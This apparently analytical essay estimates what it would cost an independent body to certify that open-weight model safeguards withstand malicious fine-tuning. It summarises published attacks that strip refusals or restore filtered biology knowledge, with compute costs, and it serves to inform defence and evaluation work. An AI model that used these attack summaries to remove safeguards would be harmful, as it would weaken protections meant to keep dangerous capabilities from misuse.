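# The cost of certifying that open-weight safeguards survive malicious fine-tuning, and who should pay

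## What a certifier would have to test and pay for

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for any given input. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can see who uses the model and for what, and can restrict or withdraw access. A company, university or nonprofit that releases the weights gives up that control. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes an open-weight model as a file that anyone with enough computing power can adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall.

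That last property makes testing before release more important for an open-weight model than for a closed one. When outside evaluators found that OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a remedy that developers who release open weights don't have, since existing copies stay in use whatever they do. It also cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the lag at only a few months. A dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model may therefore appear in an open-weight one fairly soon afterwards.

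Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected data. Most people do it for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to legal documents or to a language it handles badly. But it can also remove safeguards, the features built into the weights to prevent harmful use, such as trained refusals or gaps in knowledge created by removing dangerous material from the training data. Adversarial fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, is fine-tuning intended to remove safeguards or add a dangerous capability. Closed models are also protected by software that screens inputs and outputs, but anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without that software.

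Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at most make the work onerous. Tamper resistance is therefore measured by how much adversarial fine-tuning a safeguard withstands before it fails. A certifier, meaning a body independent of the releaser, could never honestly declare a model safe against retraining, but it could state that a particular safeguard withstood a particular attack budget. That budget would specify the amount of compute, labour and data in the hands of a competent attacker.

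### Why testing the released model is not enough

Releasers have usually estimated harm by measuring how often a model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize this method mainly because it tests only the version the releaser published. Two models might both refuse 99 out of 100 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, even if only one of them has the knowledge to answer. Brief retraining would make that model dangerous but leave the other much as it was.

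Refusals can even prevent testers from measuring a model's capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. When a closed model does this, it inconveniences the tester but gives everyone else some reassurance. If an open-weight model did it, the tester would not learn the important thing, which is what the model can do once an attacker removes the refusals.

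Evaluators get round this with a "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards, because each set gives information that the other cannot. It notes that evaluators sometimes have to build the helpful-only version themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the "safety gap", which is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. In experiments on Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap widened as the models grew. A certifier therefore cannot save money by attacking a small model and assuming that the result holds for the largest one in its family, so it has to pay for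 attacks at full size.

### Removing refusals and training up a capability

Wallace and colleagues separate two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning, and the difference between them accounts for much of the uncertainty about price.

The first is anti-refusal training. The attacker rewards or demonstrates compliance until the model stops refusing, without adding new knowledge. This is cheap and common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The usual unit of effort is the training step, a small update to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone even state-of-the-art safety fine-tuning and unlearning (training meant to erase particular knowledge) within dozens of steps. Breaking a model that resisted thousands of steps might still take only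 minutes and cost only tens of dollars.

The second kind is domain-specific capability training, in which the attacker tries to make the model better at something like biology or breaking into computers. The attacker needs suitable data, tasks that a program or an expert can score, people who know how to run this sort of training, and usually an environment where the model can train with tools such as a web browser. When OpenAI tested its own open-weight model gpt-oss, it assumed an adversary with a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time alone. A budget of $1 million is 20,000 times the cost of a $50 attack. The comparison is rough, because the smaller figure is for one attack and the larger is a ceiling on everything an adversary might try, but no plausible correction would make the two figures close.

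Which attack a certifier needs depends on what the releaser claims. If the claim is that the model refuses dangerous requests, the certifier should test it with anti-refusal training, and on present evidence the model will probably fail early and at little expense. Making the model compliant doesn't test a claim that it lacks dangerous knowledge, so for that the certifier has to try to put the knowledge back. Safeguards that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model have the better record. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which removing harmful data before training was over ten times more effective against adversarial fine-tuning than defences added afterwards. The result may depend on how the releaser filters the data, since Wallace and colleagues saw no clear benefit from filtering in gpt-oss.

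Filtering can also be bypassed without retraining. Casper and colleagues point to an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when given a relevant text, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. A certifier would therefore also want to test a filtered model with documents and search tools, both before and after fine-tuning.

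### The components of the bill

A test campaign is the full set of attacks and evaluations that a certifier runs on one model. Its cost breaks down as follows:

campaign cost = attack compute + evaluation compute + staff + expert data and human baselines + secure facilities + overhead

Attack compute is the processor time used to retrain the model. The unit is normally the GPU-hour, one graphics processor running for one hour, and the usual reference processor is the Nvidia H100. The cost is the number of runs multiplied by the processors per run, the hours per run and the hourly price per processor. In a sweep, the certifier repeats one attack with different training settings to find its strongest version, which increases the number of runs. A sweep of sixty runs, each using eight processors for five hours, takes 2,400 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a single run.

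A certifier would have to pay for the compute to test what each retrained model can do. This cost is easy to underestimate because a sweep produces many models, and testing one on long tasks with tools takes far more processor time than testing it on multiple-choice questions. Reviewers add to the cost by requesting more tests. In its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, included extra robustness checks on a single biology benchmark among its urgent recommendations.

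Staff are the engineers who design and run the attacks and the analysts who interpret the results. Their skill affects the certificate's validity as well as its price, since a failed attack can look the same in the results whether the attack was incompetent or the safeguard was strong. Expert data and human baselines are a separate cost. Specialists in virology or network security have to write and check the questions, and others have to take the same tests so that a model's score can be compared with a trained person's. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

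The certifier needs secure facilities because a successful campaign leaves it holding a dangerous model. It also holds the weights of an unreleased product, which a competitor or a government might want to steal. Overhead covers management, legal work, insurance and writing the report. The items affect one another. Experienced staff may need fewer runs to find a weakness, and a certifier that rents an already secure computing cluster should not count its security twice.

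### Why a pass costs more than a fail

One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard fails at a given budget. To certify that it holds, the certifier has to spend the whole budget on each serious kind of attack, and every attack has to fail.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a certifier tests models against four serious kinds of attack and budgets $250,000 of compute for each. A model that survives all four costs $1 million to certify. A model that fails after $10,000 of the first attack costs only $10,000 to test, because the certifier can stop there. If a model is vulnerable to only one of the attacks, and the weakness appears halfway through that attack's budget, a certifier who runs the attacks in random order will spend $500,000 on average before finding it. Running the cheapest attacks first lowers the expected cost of a fail, but a pass still costs the full $1 million.

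The same asymmetry applies within a single sweep. Let *p* be the share of training settings at which an attack works. If the certifier tries *n* settings at random, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 95% chance of at least one success requires *n* to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The table applies this to a cheap attack at $50 a run and an expensive one at $20,000 a run. Both prices are again illustrative.

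| Share of settings that break the safeguard | Runs for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost at $50 a run | Cost at $20,000 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | $700 | $280,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | $2,950 | $1.18 million |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $14,950 | $5.98 million |

Skilled attackers search better than at random, so the table probably overstates the number of runs a good team would need. It still shows why a certifier can afford to test thoroughly for refusal removal but may not be able to for capability training. The table also leaves out the advantage real attackers get from numbers. Many can search at once, and when one publishes a successful attack, the rest can copy it for the cost of a single run.

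Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, and note that nobody yet has a general understanding of which attack configurations a tester needs and which are redundant. A certifier therefore has little basis for shortening the list of attacks. Safeguards that resist one form of tampering can fail against another. Besides fine-tuning, these forms include pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging with another model, and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). Researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant training adversarially against these three. There is also no standard unit for an attack budget, since different studies count steps, tokens, compute or effort.

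The record of published defences is a reason not to rely on the releaser's own attacks, even though doing so would save money. Developers often report that their defences resist adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues know of none that has withstood more than several hundred steps when attacked by other researchers. Examples and steps are different units, so the shortfall is hard to express as a ratio. Developers also have an obvious incentive to stop attacking their own defence once it looks good. An independent certifier doesn't have that incentive, but it has to repeat the work.

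If certifiers charged for the work actually done, releasers whose safeguards hold would pay the most, while those with flimsy safeguards would pay almost nothing because testing would end early. A flat fee would avoid this, but the certifier would have to set it without knowing which models will fail early.

### How rare such testing is

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues propose evaluation approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, May 2026). They compared these approaches with the evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

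Casper and colleagues reached a similar result using a narrower criterion. As of March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. Stephen Casper co-wrote both works, so they are not fully independent. Some releasers may also have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't use unpublished tests to decide whether to trust a model.

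Many releases would have little to certify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for both Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family. A test campaign on such a model could still measure how dangerous it becomes after malicious fine-tuning, which is worth knowing before release, but it could not certify that a safeguard held. Official pressure is not making up for this lack of safeguards in the United States, where the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

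There appears to be no established certificate of tamper resistance, and no certifier that publishes its prices. Any total for a campaign is therefore an estimate based on what attackers and evaluators have reported spending, the rental price of processors and the pay of the people involved.

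## What published fine-tuning attacks have cost

The cheapest attacks with published costs remove refusals from small models. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a defence of the same name, reports several such attacks on models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. At $3 per GPU-hour, the price assumed for all dollar conversions below, each attack costs between $3 and $5.50.

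One study compared two methods of attack. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker trains the model on harmful requests paired with answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the attacker supplies only the requests and rewards the model when its own answers are harmful. The two methods cost about the same but produced very different models. In one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which trained only a small set of added parameters, reinforcement learning raised the rate of harmful answers on one test from 5.75% to 77.64%, while the model's score on school mathematics fell only from 89.4% to 87.8%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the harmful rate to between 64% and 66%, but the mathematics score fell to 49.6% in one version and 35.0% in another. A model that has stopped refusing but lost much of its reasoning ability is much less useful to a criminal, so testers who report the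 price of an attack should also report how much capability survived.

Feng and colleagues also collected the compute used in five earlier studies of harmful fine-tuning, which ranged from 0.38 to 1.08 GPU-hours. They compared these figures with the compute used for instruction tuning, which trains a raw pretrained model to follow requests. An attacker could instruction-tune a raw model without any safety training, but three published examples of instruction tuning took between 500 and 2,560 GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues put the difference at roughly 270 to 1,400 times. The upper figure is too high because it comes from comparing hours on the H200 with hours on the older A100 processor, which is around a third as fast, and from comparing smaller models with a 13-billion-parameter one. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from two 8-billion-parameter models on similar hardware.

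If a releaser publishes the raw version of an 8-billion-parameter model alongside the finished one, an attacker who finds the refusals too hard to remove can start from the raw version instead, using about 500 GPU-hours, or $1,500 of compute. Refusal training on the finished model, however tamper-resistant, therefore couldn't raise the attacker's compute bill much above $1,500.

### Filtered models under 10,000 steps of attack

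The limit doesn't apply to knowledge that a model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment behind the UK AI Security Institute's claim that filtering training data beats later defences by more than ten times. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). For some of the models, the team first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

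The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The stronger version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the weaker version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final phase and restored many of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% there. Both versions were deliberately crude because the researchers preferred losing harmless biology to missing something dangerous.

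On multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological threats, the unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered ones 34% to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. The test excluded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the choices, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones about the same as guessing. Filtering hardly changed scores on general knowledge.

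To attack the models, the team fine-tuned each one on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers over roughly 10,000 steps, and did this four times with two kinds of training. The filtered models resisted throughout. Models protected by circuit breaking, a later stage of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, lost their protection far sooner. They lost it even when the team fine-tuned them on harmless text unrelated to biology, so an attacker wouldn't need specialist data.

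This is a strong result for filtering, and in one respect the test was harsher than it looks, because the attack data included papers from which the benchmark's writers had drawn their questions. But a certifier has reasons to be cautious. O'Brien and colleagues plot the average of the four attacks and the spread around it, while a certificate has to rest on the most successful attack. The models were also weak. Their developers stopped training once the models passed 50% on the full benchmark, and say the models don't compete with other open models of their size. A filter that removes nine percentage points of knowledge from a model that had little might not do as well on one that knows far more.

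The filtered models also failed when the team fine-tuned them and gave them documents containing the answers. Circuit breaking had stopped models from using such documents before fine-tuning, but no combination of defences the team tried, including circuit breaking with filtering, withstood the combined attack. Supplying the documents would add almost nothing to the attack's compute cost.

### Does the attack cost $200?

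One published estimate puts the price of those 10,000 steps at about $200. The usual formula for training compute gives a much lower figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out and apply the corrections:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.26 × 10^19 operations

An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision normally used for training. It spends much of its time waiting for data, so 40% of that maximum is a reasonable rate for a well-run job. At that rate, the attack should take about nine GPU-hours and cost $27. It would cost $200 only if an H100 rented for more than $20 an hour.

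Some of the gap may come from how the team trained its models. To save memory, it discarded intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which raised the computation for the original training from 6 to 8.32 operations per parameter per token. If the attack had the same overhead, it would take about 12 GPU-hours.

The larger part probably comes from the difference between theoretical and actual running time. O'Brien and colleagues report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours, but don't make clear whether this covers one run or all four. If it covers all four, each took 8.5 GPU-hours, which agrees closely with the formula. If it covers one, the processors worked at only about 10% of their maximum speed, which is inefficient but not absurd for a research team that may also have been loading, saving and testing models in those hours.

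| What the bill covers | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Hourly price that would give $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, by the formula | 9 | $27 | $23 |
| One run, with the memory-saving overhead | 12 | $37 | $16 |
| 17 hours on two processors | 34 | $102 | $5.90 |
| Four runs of 17 hours each | 136 | $408 | $1.50 |

The $200 figure therefore most likely comes from 34 GPU-hours at a little under $6 each, which is well above the hourly price assumed here. It is several times too high for a single efficient run, and could be too high or too low for the whole set of four. The first two rows fit Casper and colleagues' estimate that such an attack costs tens of dollars. Their estimate that it takes minutes would hold only for an attacker with a lot of hardware, since finishing nine GPU-hours of work in ten minutes takes more than fifty GPUs.

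A certifier should still budget from recorded running times where it can get them, because the formula can greatly underestimate them. By the team's count of operations, filtering in the same project should have taken about 54 GPU-hours at 40% of maximum speed. It occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. One reason is that the keyword search ran on CPUs, presumably while many of the GPUs sat idle, and rental companies charge for idle GPUs too.

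No invoice exists for this attack, so all its dollar figures are converted from computing time or the amount of arithmetic performed. The tampering experiments ran on Isambard, a British academic computing cluster, and the cloud company CoreWeave donated the processors used to develop the filters.

### Claimed and tested resistance

The filtered models have held up unusually long. As the previous section noted, developers of other defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best result under attack by outsiders is several hundred steps. Part of that gap may come from comparing examples with steps. If each step uses a batch of 16 examples, 10,000 examples take 625 steps, which is close to "several hundred". O'Brien and colleagues' review of earlier work allows a better comparison because it counts examples, and it puts the resistance of the best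 defences at dozens or hundreds. By that measure, claimed resistance is at least ten times the resistance found in most cases. However, the two papers share their leading authors and draw on many of the same studies.

The number of training steps is a poor measure of how much compute an attack needs. Feng and colleagues used 1.67 GPU-hours for 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, or one minute of GPU time per step. The attack on the filtered models, which were almost the same size, took 3 to 12 seconds per step, so it ran 100 times as many steps with only five to twenty times as much GPU time. Readers would learn very little from a certificate of resistance to "10,000 steps" that didn't specify the kind of training.

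*Token Buncher*, by Feng's team, shows how an outside attack can narrow the claims made for a defence. It used reinforcement learning to attack RepNoise, a 2024 defence whose developers had tested it against 2,500 steps of supervised fine-tuning, which took 0.43 hours on an A100. Against the new attack, RepNoise reduced harmful answers by only 2.7%, and CTRAP, another defence against supervised fine-tuning, reduced them by 10.1%. The team was proposing its own defence, so it had an interest in making rivals look bad, but the attack took little enough compute for anyone to repeat.

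TokenBuncher itself did far better, reducing harmful answers by 52.4% on average, though its developers ran these tests themselves. The defence has two parts, and the developers also tested a version with only the first. Under the standard attack, this version gave harmful answers to between 1% and 2% of requests. Under an attack designed around the way the defence works, the figure rose to 45% on one test and 72% on another, while the full version stayed below 2% on both. A certifier who ran only the cheap standard attack would have approved both versions, including the one that failed against an informed attacker.

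Casper and colleagues observe that techniques that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to harm a model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien's team left TAR, a well-known method of this kind, out of its comparison partly for that reason and partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

The table compares the main results, including those from OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, for which Wallace and colleagues assumed a far richer attacker.

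| Model and size | Safeguard | Compute | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Ministral, 3–8 billion parameters | Refusal training | 1.00–1.83 GPU-hours | Failed | Feng and colleagues |
| Qwen, 7 billion | TokenBuncher | About 1.67 GPU-hours | Held in the developers' tests | Feng and colleagues |
| Research models, 6.9 billion | Circuit breaking | At most 8.5 or 34 GPU-hours a run | Failed early | O'Brien and colleagues |
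| Research models, 6.9 billion | Filtered training data | 8.5 or 34 GPU-hours a run | Held | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Research models, 6.9 billion | Filtering and circuit breaking together | Similar, with documents supplied | Failed | O'Brien and colleagues |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | Refusal training and reduced biology data | Seven-figure dollar ceiling | Biology scores similar to OpenAI's o3 | Wallace and colleagues |

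The budgets in the table cover computing but not labour, so they understate what the attacks cost. Somebody had to choose the training method and find out which settings worked, and a week of a competent engineer's time would cost more than all the processor time in the first five rows.

### Data, harm and the price of a pass

Training data can cost an attacker much more than compute. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more for very little money. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The benchmark they used and its collection of papers cost its creators over $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker's own collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. The benchmark's material is fairly harmless by design, and dangerous material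 would probably be harder to assemble, although they admit that nobody knows much about how the effort spent on such data relates to the damage it does.

This obstacle may not last. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) suggested that text generated by other models could greatly reduce the cost of specialized training data, though they acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how well it worked. *Deep Ignorance* concerns language models, and filtering may not protect other kinds of model equally well. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, for models trained on biological data, attackers may still be able to recover filtered capabilities through fine-tuning or find them already present in the model's internal representations.

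These prices do not measure the cost of causing harm. A model that complies with a harmful request may still give a poor answer, and doing well on multiple-choice questions about viruses is much easier than building a working weapon. The attackers in the gpt-oss test had much more to spend, but their best versions of the model scored about the same on average as o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, on four sets of biology questions run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology. They beat an existing open-weight model, DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Chan and colleagues point out that cheap fine-tuning affects only one of the costs an attacker faces, and that it also helps the people trying to stop the attack. They still expect it to increase misuse overall.

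A certifier can show that ordinary refusal training on a small model fails for less than the price of lunch, so a releaser has little excuse for not running that test first. The cost of certifying that a safeguard holds is harder to infer, because the filtered models came closest to passing and their test was limited. It covered small models and one subject, and the people who built the safeguard took part in attacking it. O'Brien and colleagues say that such tests can only give a lower bound on what a determined attacker might achieve. Their four runs cost about $400 per model at the highest estimate, but a certifier would need many more runs, with other data and other kinds of attack, on models that may be a hundred times larger.

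## The computing bill for a credible test campaign

The computing bill depends first on how many attacks a certifier runs. In one broad campaign, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 open-weight models would still refuse harmful requests under nine kinds of attack. Six were deliberate fine-tuning attacks, two imitated ordinary customisation on harmless data, and one interfered with the model's internal calculations while it ran, without changing its weights.

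The team ran 40 trials of each attack on each model, using search software that chose the training settings for each trial based on earlier results. Nine attacks at 40 trials each come to as many as 360 runs per model, or 7,560 for all 21 models. By the formula for random searches given earlier, 40 random trials have a 95% chance of finding a successful setting if at least 7% of settings work, and a guided search should do better.

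The team scored each tampered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. The team then picked the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit stops a tester from counting wrecked models as successes. Without it, for one attack on Qwen3-8B, the team would have picked a version that got only 18% of the general questions right, down from 59%.

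Every model failed, including five versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had defended. The worst version of each model scored above 0.74. TAR, the method that O'Brien's team had found expensive and delicate, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves and repeated the sweeps, but none withstood the full set of attacks.

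Some of the defences worked against a weaker attacker. When the team limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence configuration in that experiment scored at least 0.82. A certifier that ran only the weaker attack to save on computing could therefore have passed a defence that did almost nothing against the stronger one.

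### Where a sweep could be smaller

One attack produced the highest harm score on 14 of the 21 models, but a different one did on the other seven. A certifier can usually fail a model with a single attack, which saves money, but it needs to run the others as well to pass a model or to state how badly its refusals fail.

A better way to save is to use attacks that train fewer weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which takes far less memory. Across the 21 models, the harmful versions of full fine-tuning and LoRA averaged 0.82 and 0.81, so LoRA was about as good at removing refusals. It might do less well at teaching a model something new, which these experiments didn't test.

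Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the team also tested two larger ones, with 30 trials per attack. Under LoRA, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached a harm score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. A second attack on the larger Qwen3 scored 0.88, almost the same as on the smaller one. The two large models took 90 runs in total, while the full protocol would have needed 720. In these experiments, which the team calls preliminary, there was no sign that larger models are harder to tamper with.

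TamperBench is a better guide to the number of runs than to their cost. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided the computing cluster, so the team didn't rent processors at market prices. TamperBench's attacks were also short. The LoRA attack on the larger models used 64 examples, which at perhaps 500 tokens each would be 32,000 tokens per pass through the data. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. A certifier testing a claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge would need attacks closer in length to the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and might need to try as many settings as TamperBench did, because nobody knows which would work best.

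### How to turn tokens into GPU-hours

The previous section used a formula for the arithmetic in a training run. Large models need a small change to it. Many of them now use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into separate parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The parameters used for one token are the active parameters, and they determine the amount of arithmetic:

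operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is again the H100's maximum, utilisation is the share of it that the processor achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The estimates here assume 20% utilisation, half the earlier rate, because when short runs are spread over many processors, the processors spend more of their time waiting for data and for each other.

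For a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and an attack on 300 million tokens, the calculation is:

6 × 32 billion × 300 million ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 operations

5.8 × 10^19 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.2 × 3,600) ≈ 80 GPU-hours

A sweep of 360 such runs takes about 29,000 GPU-hours. The model dimensions are those of Kimi K2, which the Kimi Team (2025) released with open weights.

Memory needs depend on total parameters, because the processors have to hold the whole model even if they use only a small part of it for each token. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the correction calculated in the current step, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages used to set the size of each correction. For 1 trillion parameters, that comes to 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a certifier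 would need 200 of them to hold the training state, and more to hold the data passing through the model.

### What a GPU-hour costs in late 2026

The $3 per GPU-hour used so far is close to the August market rate reported by the data company Silicon Data, which had risen from just under $2 in January to nearly $3, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). But a certifier running occasional, short campaigns would probably rent on demand at list price, which is higher. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists an H100 at $4.50 per GPU-hour on demand. The price was $3.85 until the end of September, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. All estimates from here on use $4.50, so a reader who prefers $3 can cut them by a third.

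Other prices vary widely. Spheron, a rental company with an obvious interest in the comparison, quotes its competitor CoreWeave at $6.16 per GPU-hour with a minimum of eight GPUs, and its own price at $2.65. Customers who commit for longer pay less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The 29,000 GPU-hours would cost $68,000 at the March contract price, $131,000 at Nebius' rate and $179,000 at CoreWeave's.

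Nebius also rents spare H100s from $0.79 an hour, but can take them back at any time. A certifier could use these for some of its work on small models, where an interrupted run costs little to repeat. It would be much less likely to keep 200 spare processors together long enough to train a large model. Even at full price, capacity may be hard to find. SemiAnalysis described on-demand capacity as sold out across all GPU types early in 2026.

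A certificate should therefore state its attack budget in GPU-hours as well as dollars. On the one-year contracts, $1 million bought about 588,000 GPU-hours in October 2025 but only 426,000 five months later, so two models certified against "a $1 million attack" on those dates would have been tested with quite different amounts of computing.

### Four models compared

The table applies the same assumptions to four models, the largest of which is Kimi K3. *Kimi K3*, the developer Moonshot AI's own description of the model, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, with each token passing through 16 of 896 experts. NVIDIA (2026) lists the same parameter counts, but probably took them from Moonshot AI. For gpt-oss-120b, the table uses the commonly quoted figure of 5.1 billion active parameters.

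| Model | Active parameters | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 360 runs | Cost of 360 runs | H100s needed to hold the training state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 18 | 6,400 | $29,000 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 13 | 4,600 | $21,000 | 24 |
| 1-trillion-parameter model | 32 billion | 80 | 29,000 | $131,000 | 200 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 260 | 95,000 | $425,000 | 560 |

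The figure of 18 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model can be compared with a real attack. O'Brien's team recorded either 8.5 or 34 GPU-hours per run on a model of nearly the same size, depending on how one reads the team's account. There is no such check for the larger models. Every cost in the table would double if utilisation were 10% and halve if it were 40%.

Attacking gpt-oss-120b costs less than attacking a model with 7 billion parameters because gpt-oss uses only about 4% of its parameters for each token, while the smaller model uses all of them. But the saving is only in arithmetic. An attacker would need 24 processors to fully fine-tune gpt-oss, compared with two for the 7-billion-parameter model.

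That difference affects the bill because a certifier pays for reserved processors even when they are idle. On 200 H100s, 80 GPU-hours of training take only 24 minutes, but the software also has to load the model and prepare the cluster beforehand and save the result afterwards. If this takes half an hour per run, 360 runs on the 1-trillion-parameter model would use another 36,000 GPU-hours and add $162,000, which is more than the training itself costs. The same half-hour would add $454,000 on Kimi K3 and only about $2,000 on the 7-billion-parameter model.

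Certifiers can reduce this waste by using LoRA. The frozen weights of the 1-trillion-parameter model then take up two bytes each and fit on 25 H100s, so the cost of starting 360 runs falls from $162,000 to about $20,000. An engineer could also keep the model loaded between runs or try several settings at once. Using processors with more memory helps too. The H200 has 141 gigabytes, so 15 servers with eight H200s each could hold the full training state. At Nebius' price of $5.40 per GPU-hour, they would cost $648 an hour, compared with $900 for 200 H100s.

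Training makes up very little of the cost of a short attack on refusals. If each run used 1 million tokens, 360 runs on the 1-trillion-parameter model would need about 97 GPU-hours of arithmetic, or $440. Nearly all the rest of the bill would come from loading the model and testing it afterwards. So a thorough refusal test is affordable even for a very large model, at around $20,000 before evaluation. The six-figure sums come from attacks long enough to restore missing knowledge.

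A certifier would also have to cover attacks that need no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that such attacks were effective against models defended against fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's deeper attack on gpt-oss

A sweep tries many fairly simple attacks. A well-funded attacker might instead put most of its money into a few long training runs designed to make the model as capable as possible. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, is the main public example of this approach.

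Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a seven-figure GPU budget, technical expertise, a good system for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect specialist data. They assumed that this attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. The budget is the imagined attacker's, not what OpenAI spent on the study. Seven figures also covers a wide range. At $4.50 an hour, $1 million buys about 222,000 GPU-hours and $9 million buys 2 million.

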